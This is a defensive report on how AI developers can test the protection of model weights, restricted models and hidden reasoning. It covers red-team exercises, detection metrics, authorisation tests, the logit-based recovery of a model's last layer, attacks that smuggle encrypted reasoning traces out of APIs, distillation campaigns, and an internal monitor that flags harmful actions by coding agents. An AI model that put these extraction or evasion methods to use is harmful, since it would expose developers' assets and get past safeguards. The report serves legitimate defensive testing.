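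In a similar case in October 2026, Cybernews researchers found an open storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reports that the bucket also exposed business documents. Nobody has confirmed malicious access, but an owner can rule out earlier visitors only if it kept complete access logs.

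A company can lose data through a supplier even when its own storage is secure. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, disclosed its second security incident. The incident exposed customer data and some conversations with the AI assistant made by Notion, a note-taking company, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026). A penetration test of Notion's own servers alone would not have covered the systems where these conversations leaked.

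Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet, only 2 per cent of which had a login check at the web level. Mysterium sells privacy software, and its count does not distinguish a hobbyist's experiment from a company's main server. Some of the endpoints may also have had other protection. But if even a small share of them were badly protected company systems, there would be hundreds of such systems.

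An outside scan can find faults like these, and a developer can run one every day. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that one penetration test a year may be enough if the organisation scans regularly in between. A year between tests is probably too long for a fast-growing AI company. The exposed DeepSeek logs began on 6 January 2025, and Wiz had found them by the end of the month. If the database went online around the time the logs began, an annual test in December would have been too early to find the fault. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend a new review after any major change.

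### Time, exclusions and skill

A typical penetration test is short. Two testers working for three weeks, for example, put in six person-weeks. RAND's SL3 attacker has ten experienced people for several months, and ten people working for three months put in about 130 person-weeks, more than 20 times as much. If the two testers fail to break in, the developer has learned little about what the larger group could do. One response is to keep testers on permanently. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that the company had hired the security firm SpecterOps for continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, but it gave no findings.

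Exclusions can remove the most important systems from the test. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that an organisation considers too critical to attack. At an AI developer, the equivalent is a cluster in the middle of an expensive training run. The manager has a good reason to refuse the test, since testers sometimes crash systems, but a real attacker could still target the cluster. The team could wait for a pause between runs or attack an idle part of the cluster that has the same settings. If neither is possible, the report should state the exclusion next to the result.

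Results also depend on who does the testing. Scarfone and colleagues note that a general security tester may not be familiar with specialised equipment such as industrial control systems, and recommend adding an expert. The same probably applies to training clusters, because few general testers have used their job schedulers and storage. AI agents can now do some of the testing, but someone still has to judge whether the findings are real.

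Staff can distort the result without meaning to. Administrators who know that a test is coming sometimes tighten settings beforehand and loosen them afterwards, so the testers' report is accurate only for the system as it was during the test. Scarfone and colleagues recommend occasional unannounced tests for this reason.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty has no closing date, and the system's owner pays for the vulnerabilities people find instead of days worked. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, so the owner does not depend on the skill of one team. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In 2025 OpenAI raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000.

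These bounty programmes usually exclude the model's answers. Anthropic's policy dated 7 May 2026 limits its public bounty to weaknesses in its infrastructure and code, and directs reports of jailbreaks to a separate address. In March OpenAI (2026) added a second programme for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws, with rewards of up to $7,500, as Quinn reports. It covers, for example, planted text that makes an AI agent leak a user's private information, but the attack must work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, although a real attacker could keep trying. The programme also excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI asks researchers who find a way to reach data beyond their permissions to report it to the security bounty instead.

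Because strangers do the testing, the rules on proof are strict. Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a weakness only as far as needed to show that it exists, and to keep none of the data they find. It also requires a working demonstration, which discourages people from submitting raw output from scanners or AI tools. In return, it promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy in good faith. OpenAI, in an older version of its rules from when the top reward was still $20,000, told researchers who found other people's data to stop, report it and delete every copy. It offered rewards for work on the disclosure of weights or training data only "in some very limited cases", and asked researchers to submit those findings as research papers.

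The policies also show which problems a developer already knows about. Anthropic warns that it will probably close as duplicates any new reports of ways to bypass its coding agent's permission prompt, because it is working on a broader fix. The company also judged users' review of this prompt to be weak. Researchers who want to be paid have less reason to look for new bypasses, though an attacker could still use one.

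A reward of $100,000 is a lot for an independent researcher but very little compared with the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. A thief could offer far more for the same discovery. Bounties therefore mainly attract people who prefer legal income and public credit. Their results are weak evidence of what a well-funded criminal group would find.

The exclusions cover several of the routes to the weights that RAND lists. Anthropic does not pay for attacks that involve an insider, deceive its staff, break into a building or hijack a software component that its products depend on. Inviting the public to try most of these would be reckless. But a developer that receives no reports about bribed employees or break-ins can't conclude that it is secure against them. It has to hire testers under separate rules of engagement to find out.

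## Red-team exercises and tests of detection

A bandwidth limit that stretches a theft over three weeks protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft during those weeks. A developer can test whether its staff would notice by running a red-team exercise, in which testers try to obtain the weights undetected while the staff who defend the network work as usual.

| | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
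|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find exploitable weaknesses in agreed systems | Reach a set goal by any permitted route |
| Who knows about it | Usually the staff who run and defend the systems | A handful of people |
| Length | Often a few weeks | Several months |
| Main measures | Weaknesses found, and how serious they are | How far the testers got, what defenders noticed, and how quickly |

Penetration testers who find a weak server report it and look for the next one. Red-team testers may leave many weak servers alone because every extra action could get them detected. Their report is therefore a poor inventory of weaknesses, and a developer that wants a thorough inventory should run a penetration test first.

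### How banks run threat-led tests

The most detailed public procedures for such exercises come from finance. British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, and the European Central Bank maintains a similar one for the European Union, called TIBER-EU. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo these tests at least every three years. All three call for threat-led testing, in which the testers base their actions on intelligence about likely attackers.

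The table compares the timing in the Bank of England's 2024 guide to the British scheme, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, with the timing in the European Commission's binding DORA rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

| Phase | CBEST, typical length | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 weeks | Scope document due within 6 months of the authority's notice |
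| Intelligence | 10 weeks | Usually about 4 weeks of gathering |
| Attack | 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of live attack |
| Closure | 4 weeks | Testers' report within 4 weeks, joint replay within 10 |

In practice, a CBEST project takes nine to twelve months on average.

During preparation, the bank forms a small control group, the only staff who know about the test. The Bank of England wants the group to include senior people from the top of the incident escalation chain. If the defenders raise the alarm, it reaches someone who can stop them from calling the police or shutting down a payment system. The test is kept secret because, according to the European Commission, staff who expected it would be more alert than usual. Testing firms under CBEST must tell the regulator if they suspect that a client has warned its security team or kept weak systems out of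 scope.

Next, an outside intelligence company studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, such as leaked passwords or exposed servers. It avoids touching the bank's systems where possible, to keep from alerting the defenders. It then proposes attack scenarios, and under DORA the head of the control group chooses at least three. At most one may be based on a threat that is still speculative. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires that the scenarios together threaten the secrecy of information, the integrity of data and the availability of a service. Each scenario has "flags", specific targets that the testers try to reach.

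The testers then attack the bank's live systems and report to the control group every week. Unlike real attackers, who may prepare for months, they have limited time and must obey the law, so if they get stuck they can ask for a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over a flag or switch off a security control. The testers record each leg-up because it changes what the result means. If they reached the target only after the bank gave them an internal account, the outer defences held for the length of the test and the inner ones failed.

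When the attack phase ends, the control group tells the defenders what happened. The testers must remove their backdoors and securely delete any passwords they obtained. The ECB prefers to leave this clean-up until after the joint sessions. For a weight store, it is probably safer to remove the access at once and recreate it for the replay.

### Joint sessions with the defenders

In the replay, testers and defenders compare the testers' log with the defenders' records, action by action. If a system recorded nothing, the company needs better logging. If it recorded the action but raised no alarm, someone has to write or adjust a detection rule. If an alarm went off and nobody acted, the cause may be too many false alarms or too few staff.

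The red team of attackers and the blue team of defenders usually then hold a joint practical session, called purple teaming. The red team might repeat an attack while the blue team adjusts its alarms, or might try a route it had no time for earlier. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) also suggests discussing planned fixes with the red team, who can point out how they would get around them.

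Testers and defenders work together during the attack phase only as a last resort. If defenders notice something early, the control group can tell them it is a local penetration test or pause the exercise until they relax. The ECB warns that testers commonly waste such a pause by resuming with the method the defenders have already detected.

If defenders keep catching the testers near the end, the two sides can switch to "catch-and-release". The defenders report each detection over a dedicated channel, the testers confirm that the activity was theirs, and the defenders unblock the account so that the test can continue. A company that caught the testers inside the weight store can then still learn whether it would have noticed them taking the files out. But the defenders now expect an attack, so their later detection times will look better than they would in normal work.

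### Measuring detection

Time to detect is the period from an attacker's action until a defender recognises it as a probable attack. Time to contain is the period from that recognition until the attacker can no longer continue. Detection coverage is the share of the attacker's actions that defenders detect.

Suppose testers carry out 40 actions. The company's systems record 30 of them and raise an alarm for 14, and the defenders recognise eight as hostile. Detection coverage is 20 per cent if a person must recognise the attack, but 75 per cent if a log entry is enough, so a report should define what counts as a detection.

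Average detection times can mislead because they leave out the actions that defenders missed. If defenders recognised eight of 40 red-team actions after a median of two hours, the other 32 have no detection time and drop out of the calculation. A team that misses every slow, careful action can therefore have a better median than a team that eventually finds some of them. Reports should always give detection times alongside coverage, the share of actions that defenders recognised.

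Defenders who detect only a small share of an intruder's actions can still catch a long attack. If each action had an independent 20 per cent chance of detection, an intruder who took ten actions would escape notice only 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). But detections are rarely independent. If an intruder stays on machines that send no logs, taking more actions does not raise the chance of detection.

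CBEST testers assess a bank's detection and response within two weeks of the attack phase, partly by interviewing its security staff. The bank can't vet the results before the regulator receives them.

### The bandwidth limit as a race

The table shows how long it takes to send one terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) at different outbound limits, in bits per second.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 TB |
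|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

The limit works only if defenders can detect and stop a transfer before it finishes, and if no route bypasses the limit. For example, suppose defenders notice a transfer after five days and need another day to stop it. At 1 Mbit/s, the thief has copied about 65 gigabytes by then, or 6.5 per cent of the file. At 100 Mbit/s, the thief has already had the whole file for five days.

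The limit must also apply to the whole environment. If each machine may send 1 Mbit/s, a thief who controls 100 machines can send the terabyte in 22 hours. Compressing the weights would shorten the transfer further.

An exercise can time detection and response using a dummy file like the one penetration testers send out to measure transfer speed. The file should also match the real weights in format and permissions, because some alarms trigger only on particular file types. The testers note when the first alarm sounds, when a person recognises the theft and when the transfer stops. They should try several speeds, since an alarm set to catch large bursts may miss a slow transfer.

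At 1 Mbit/s, sending a terabyte takes longer than DORA's 12-week minimum for the attack phase. The testers should therefore start the transfer in the first days, with a leg-up if necessary, while colleagues work on the earlier steps. They don't have to finish it. If the developer expects to notice a theft within a week and nobody has reacted after a month, the control has failed.

The testers send a smaller dummy file by every route they can find to see whether any of them avoids the limit. They might copy it to another cloud account, include it in a backup, send it over a supplier's connection or carry it out on a disk. The file has to be large enough for them to measure the transfer speed. Any network route faster than the limit is a finding, even if an alarm sounds.

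Testers should give the same attention to approved routes for moving weights. Anthropic, for example, offers its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer that runs models in several places probably needs a fast way to move weights between those places, and the testers should find out who can use it.

### Automated simulations and decoy credentials

Even a yearly exercise leaves long gaps in which detection can break. Attack-simulation software fills some of them by running harmless versions of known attacks, often every day, and checking whether they trigger the right alarm. For example, a program could read a dummy weight file from an unusual account each night and report a fault if no alert appears within ten minutes. A daily test of this kind would probably have caught Anthropic's eleven-month classifier failure on the first day.

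A commentator quoted by Professional Security blamed banks' trouble in detecting CBEST attacks partly on poorly tuned detection rules, and recommended automated testing alongside the exercises. But defenders can end up tuning their alarms to the exact actions that the testing software repeats, and a high score is then weak evidence that they would detect an attacker who does something slightly different.

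A decoy credential is a fake key or file that no legitimate user has a reason to use, so any use of it signals an intruder. A developer might leave one in a research notebook, next to the real keys that an intruder would look for. The key must not give access to anything, and the system that receives it must raise an alarm.

The chance of catching someone this way depends on how many keys they try. Suppose an intruder finds 20 keys, four of them decoys, and tries five at random. The chance of avoiding every decoy is (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or 28 per cent, so the chance of catching this intruder is 72 per cent.

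The calculation assumes that the intruder can't tell the decoys from real keys, which may be wrong if real keys have a recent history of use and decoys have none. A red-team exercise can test this assumption if the control group doesn't tell the testers where the decoys are. Before the exercise, someone should use each decoy once to check that the alarm reaches a person. Leaked-key scanners and curious employees will also set off decoys, and if this happens often, defenders may start to ignore the alarms. Decoys don't help against an insider who already has a valid key and doesn't try any others.

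### Insiders, deception and buildings

The Bank of England requires every CBEST project to consider malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers. These scenarios test the controls inside the network, where defences may be weaker than at the edge. The testers and the control group agree on the imaginary insider's job, access and knowledge of the business. The Bank recommends considering real user profiles and working devices, because a new account on an unfamiliar laptop may trigger alerts that a real employee's wouldn't.

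At an AI developer, testers could play a researcher who is allowed to run jobs on the training cluster but not to copy model weights. The exercise would show whether monitoring can distinguish the start of a theft from ordinary research. This is harder than detecting an outsider, because the researcher has good reasons to read large files at odd hours.

Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information. Testers might send staff a fake email, or phone the help desk and ask it to replace a lost security key. The time between the first mistake and the first report is a more useful measure than the common one, the share of people who fall for an email, because one victim can be enough for an attacker. If someone enters a password three minutes after the email arrives and the first colleague reports it after 40, the attacker has had 37 minutes before the defenders could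 begin to respond. The ECB requires the test plan to set ethical boundaries for such tricks and to protect the privacy of the people involved.

The schemes treat physical entry differently. The ECB allows testers to enter a building and plant a device if the company has formally consented and the testers stay within the law. The Bank of England lists physical attacks among the scenarios that may fall outside a CBEST test, and suggests exploring them separately. Testers who enter a building should carry a signed letter of authorisation and the phone number of someone in the control group, in case a guard stops them.

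AI developers have reason to include such tests. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and, citing the *Financial Times*, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" in the company's offices. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. A developer can test its defences against bugs by hiding an inert device and timing how long a sweep takes to find it. It could test its vetting with an invented job applicant, although lawyers would have to approve the false documents.

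### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could use most of the procedure. The ECB designed TIBER-EU so that other sectors could use it, and its three kinds of scenario fit AI assets well. In a test of secrecy, the flag could be a dummy weight file. In a test of integrity, it could be a labelled record that the testers add to a protected dataset. In a test of availability, the testers could get as far as being able to stop a training run, without stopping it. The control group would need someone with authority over the training cluster, and probably a contact at the company that owns the computers.

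The three-year interval would be too long for an AI developer, which may replace most of its computing systems in that time. Brundage and colleagues propose new reviews after major changes, periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, and continuous automated checks of things that change fast. For detection, that could mean a full exercise every year, a shorter one whenever a new cluster opens, and daily simulations.

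In finance, regulators choose which firms are tested, follow the tests and approve key documents. An AI developer that organises its own exercise can narrow the scope or stop the test early without anyone outside knowing. CREST, which accredits security testers, offers guidance on threat-led testing in finance, with or without a regulator's involvement. A developer could follow a similar approach and have its board or an outside auditor approve the scope.

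Qualified testers who also know training clusters may be hard to find. DORA requires an external team to have a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Testers also have less threat intelligence to use than they do for banks, which have decades of recorded attacks to study, because there are few public accounts of attempts to steal model weights.

### What AI developers have disclosed

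AI developers have published little about exercises against their own defenders. OpenAI had hired SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks, and in April 2026 the firm listed OpenAI among the organisations where it had worked with red teams and defenders (SpecterOps, 2026). Neither this announcement nor OpenAI's own announcement in 2025 disclosed a detection time or whether the testers had reached any model weights. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, attacks the company's models with planted instructions rather than testing its defenders.

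Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it plans for six kinds of attack on its model weights, including physical ones, and combines controls that prevent, detect and respond to them. Its account of weight security contains no results from exercises. Outside evaluators have begun to test how well developers monitor their own AI agents.

The same Anthropic report does give detection figures for one internal monitor, an AI model that looks for harmful actions by the company's coding agents. In an early trial, the monitor flagged 91 per cent of 187 simulated sessions containing subtle attacks. It also flagged all 37 sessions in one set of attacks from outside researchers and 98 per cent of 46 in another. In the most realistic trial, staff edited five real sessions to include an attack, and the monitor caught all five. Five successes are weak evidence, because a monitor that caught only 55 per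 cent of such attacks would have a 5 per cent chance of catching five in a row (0.55^5).

These figures measure how often the monitor flags sessions it examines. For over 90 per cent of employees, it runs on at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands. Each check also covers earlier actions in the session, so an attack near the start has more chances to be caught than one in the last command. The monitor raises about 10,000 flags a week. A second model, which Anthropic left out of the trial, discards common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. The share of attacks that a person would recognise could therefore be much lower than 91 per cent.

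## Tests of who can use a model and what can be copied through its interface

An attacker who uses a model or copies its abilities through the interface doesn't move a large file across the network, so a bandwidth limit doesn't help. Developers use authorisation, the rules on who may do what with which model, to keep the wrong people out. To stop permitted users from copying a model, they limit queries, hide some outputs and watch for suspicious patterns.

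### The authorisation matrix

To test authorisation, the tester writes down what policy allows for each combination of role, model and action. They then try each combination with an account of the right kind and look for differences. Part of an invented matrix might look like this:

| Who asks | Public model | Restricted model | Public model with safety classifiers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
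| Invited partner | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Labelling contractor | Allow if assigned | Refuse | Refuse |
| Staff researcher | Allow | Allow | Allow with approval |
| Holder of a revoked key | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The "refuse" cells need the most attention because a fault that lets a forbidden request succeed can last for months without anyone reporting it, whereas staff soon complain when a permitted request fails.

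A real matrix is much larger. Twelve roles, 15 models and eight actions make 1,440 combinations, but a program can try them all every night with short, harmless prompts. The developer should also run it whenever someone adds a model, because a new model's default permissions may be too broad. The program has to cover every route to the models, including cloud resellers, internal tools and suppliers' platforms, since each may check permissions separately.

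Testers should measure how long a key keeps working after it is revoked. The tester creates a key, uses it, revokes it and keeps sending requests by every route until all of them fail. Some servers may still accept the key because they store recent login decisions, and a session that was already open may keep working after the key is revoked. When a contractor leaves, the tester should also try any keys the contractor created for programs to use.

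For some restricted models, a user's authorisation determines which safeguards apply. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers and Mythos 5 is open only to invited organisations. A Fable 5 customer who got around the classifiers would in effect have the restricted model. The matrix should therefore record which safeguards should apply in each cell, and the tester should send a harmless test phrase that the classifiers must block.

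A matrix can also leave out a role. Anthropic's February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A tester who took the roles from that report would have missed the labelling contractors. Taking them from a full list of keys and their holders is safer.

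### The contractor key of April 2026

A few labelling contractors, who write and grade answers used to train models, got a key to Anthropic's models through a flaw in a data collection platform. They used it to access models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. Such access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, running without its biological classifiers.

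Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights, saw customer data or entered the company's core networks, according to The Next Web. But Anthropic learned of the incident only after more than 99 per cent of Mythos Preview's exposure time had passed.

Press reports from that month probably describe the same case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's address from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the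 AI training company Mercor. Anthropic later described a software flaw rather than borrowed credentials, so the match isn't certain. If it is the same case, keeping the address secret gave the model some protection until the group guessed it, which is another reason to give testers such details in advance.

Running the contractor row every night would probably have caught the fault. The program would have requested every model in the catalogue with the platform's key. On the first night that Mythos Preview responded, the result would have conflicted with the policy, and the exposure could have ended within a day instead of two weeks. A test of the public interface alone would have missed the fault, because the access ran through the vendor environment.

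The nightly test would not have found the flaw that gave the contractors the key. Finding that flaw would require a penetration test of the platform. The key would also have passed the nightly test if the platform served many projects and needed access to every model, including Mythos Preview. In that case, only the platform's own software would have prevented a contractor from using the restricted model, and the fix is to issue a separate key for each project. A daily comparison of the models each key has used with the models assigned to its holder would provide another chance to notice misuse.

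### Reading a model's width from its answers

A user who stays within their permissions can still learn something about a model's internals. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two commercial models through their ordinary interfaces.

To choose its next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It gets these scores by multiplying an internal list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, by a large table of weights, *W*:

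*z = Wh*

If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, then *z* has 50,000 entries and *W* has 50,000 rows and 2,048 columns. The length of the hidden state is called the model's hidden width, and developers often keep it secret.

Every *z* is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns, so the score lists lie in a space of only 2,048 dimensions, although each list contains 50,000 numbers. If the hidden width were two, for example, any third list would be a weighted sum of the first two, however long the lists were, unless the first two were multiples of each other.

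An attacker can use this to find the hidden width. They collect more score lists than the width they expect, put them side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. About 2,048 will be large and the rest will be close to zero. The number of large values is the hidden width. The same calculation also gives *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

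The interfaces of the time didn't return full score lists, but some returned the scores of the most likely tokens and let users raise or lower any token's score, which together allowed the researchers to reconstruct the full lists. They recovered the last layers of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage for less than $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had given permission and helped confirm the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, which disadvantaged customers who had used the same features for legitimate work.

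A developer can repeat this test on its own interface and check the result exactly, because it knows the model's true width. If the singular values drop at that width, the interface reveals it. If they don't, the developer can be reassured only about the queries and interface features it tried, as with any failed attack. The attack recovers only one of the model's many layers, so it does not produce a model that anyone can run.

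### Measuring a defence against distillation

Distillation worries developers more because the copier does not need the original weights. The copier's model is called the student and the original the teacher. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power the copier has.

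The teacher's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer, is particularly useful for training because it includes dead ends and corrections. Developers therefore often show users only a summary. To find out how much this helps, they can play the copier:

1. Measure a student model's score before training (*B*).
2. Train one copy of it on unprotected outputs and measure its score (*U*).
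3. Train another copy on protected outputs from the same prompts, with the same settings, and measure its score (*P*).
4. Compare the gains. The defence has removed a share of 1 − (*P* − *B*)/(*U* − *B*).

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used a test of this kind. According to ai.rud.is, the company counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the student model improves at coding, offensive hacking or biology tasks. Anthropic tested two defences. The first summarises the model's reasoning, and the second uses a smaller model to rewrite the text that the model writes between tool uses, turning passages of 50 to 500 tokens into shorter paraphrases.

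Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from real use. With the defences, these student models gained clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time, the defences applied only to Fable 5, and a bug had weakened the paraphrasing on one of its interfaces for a few days after launch. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

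In October Anthropic reported that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The 8.6-point difference would be 42 per cent of the gain from full reasoning if the student scored 60 per cent before training, and 83 per cent if it scored 70 per cent. In both cases the copier would still get a better model by training on summaries.

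OpenAI published a similar experiment on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The student models learned from records of coding and defensive security work, and some then had a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for correct answers. The table shows their scores on two hacking tests, as given in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The token budget is the amount of reasoning each student could use during the test.

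| Hacking test | Reinforcement learning | Token budget | Learned from summaries | Learned from full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | No | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | Yes | Largest (about 520,000) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | Yes | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | No | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Yes | Largest (about 520,000) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

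The student trained on full reasoning did better than the student trained on summaries at the largest token budget, but worse at 16,000 tokens. A developer that tested only at a low budget could have concluded that summaries help a copier. Reinforcement learning improved the summary-trained student's score on SEC-bench Pro by 29 points, more than the earlier 12-point gap between the two students. A copier with enough computing power can therefore make up much of what the summaries withhold, and a test that omits reinforcement learning may overrate the defence.

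The copier may also process the outputs before training. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) built models that write a plausible chain of reasoning from a question, its answer and, if available, the summary. Students trained on these reconstructions became substantially better at reasoning. *The Distillation Game* tested several leading defences using students that give extra weight to the most useful examples. On two sets of mathematics problems, these students recovered substantially more ability than the usual test suggests. Any test should therefore include at least one student trained by a team whose job is to beat the defence.

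O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding a model's reasoning from users because they pay for that text and need it to notice when an AI agent starts to go wrong.

### The reasoning-trace flaw of October 2026

Summaries protect a model's reasoning only if users can't get the original another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send the user's software an encrypted copy of the original reasoning, which the user can't read. The software returns it with the next message so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

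In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green examined these encrypted blocks as a weekend project, which he described in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. By August a group of European researchers had turned his observation into a working attack on all three companies. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* explains that the blocks were not tied to the conversation they came from, so an attacker could pass a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model and get it to write out the text. The researchers warned that the attack could also expose passwords and personal data in the records of AI agents. The attack stopped working after the companies made changes.

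The security firm Xint repeated the attack in August and confirmed that it failed. That same month, Xint found another way to extract the reasoning through OpenAI's interface, using the feature that condenses long conversations. OpenAI's repair had blocked attempts to pass reasoning to a different model, but this feature could still read it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid a $6,000 bounty, according to *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026).

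The system would have passed a retest of the original attack throughout those two months. To find the second flaw, a tester would have had to list every feature that can read the protected reasoning and try to get the text out through each one. This list is a kind of authorisation matrix with features instead of people as its rows.

The age of the test account also matters. 许 reports that Anthropic's own repair stops API accounts created after 31 August 2026 from editing earlier parts of a conversation with two of its newest models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A tester with only a new account would see that restriction work but learn nothing about older accounts, so the tests need at least one of those too.

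OpenAI now measures how well it protects its models' reasoning by using AI attackers that adapt to what they see and have only the information available to an outside user. Their average success rate at extracting a model's reasoning about an earlier question was 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. The models differed as well as the defences, so the defences may not account for the whole improvement.

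If the average rate of 0.9 per cent applied to every attempt, collecting 10,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 1.1 million attempts, compared with about 44,000 at the old rate. Known copying campaigns have made many more than 1.1 million requests.

### One attacker with thousands of accounts

Three Chinese companies made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The benefit to each company is less clear. DeepSeek's exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

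The average account in these campaigns made fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy customer could exceed in a week. In a separate campaign against OpenAI in July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests over two days to try to extract reasoning. They averaged at most four requests each, so no workable limit on a single account would have stopped the campaign. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

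A rate-limit test can still establish how much one account can get. The tester sends requests faster and faster until the system refuses, then checks whether a second key, a different cloud platform or another account in the same organisation provides a fresh allowance. The tester also checks that the limit counts every kind of use, because a spending limit can't restrain use that is barely recorded as spending. *GhostCompact* (Becker, 2026) describes an accounting bug, reported by Xint in October 2026, that made OpenAI's models nearly free to use.

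The result is a ceiling for each account, and an attacker can raise the total by using more accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day, one account would take 274 years to make ten million requests. A network of 20,000 accounts, about the size of one that Anthropic found, would take five days. The result is therefore of little use for judging large-scale copying until someone also measures how easily the attacker can get accounts and how long they last.

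Testers can measure the cost of getting many accounts by trying to open as many as possible with a fixed budget. The attempts should include the routes Anthropic found fraudsters used most: educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes. If an account costs $5 to set up and stays open for three days at 100 requests a day, ten million requests need about 33,000 accounts, which cost $167,000 plus the price of the queries. If an identity check raises the cost to $50 an account, the accounts cost about $1.7 million. That may deter a small company, but it is still far less than the cost of training a leading model.

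Faster bans also raise the price of an attack if the usage limit applies over short periods. Anthropic has reportedly banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. But if an account can use its whole daily allowance in the first hour, a ban in the second hour doesn't reduce the number of requests it makes that day. The tester should therefore measure both how long an account lasts and how many requests it completes before the ban.

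Query monitoring is meant to find connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing or thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. To test it, a small team can run an imitation campaign from a few hundred accounts without telling the staff who watch for fraud. The team should mix in ordinary requests, as the real network of 20,000 accounts did. It should record how many requests it completes before the first ban, what share of the accounts the defenders connect, and whether replacement accounts last longer. It should also switch to a new model halfway through, because MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

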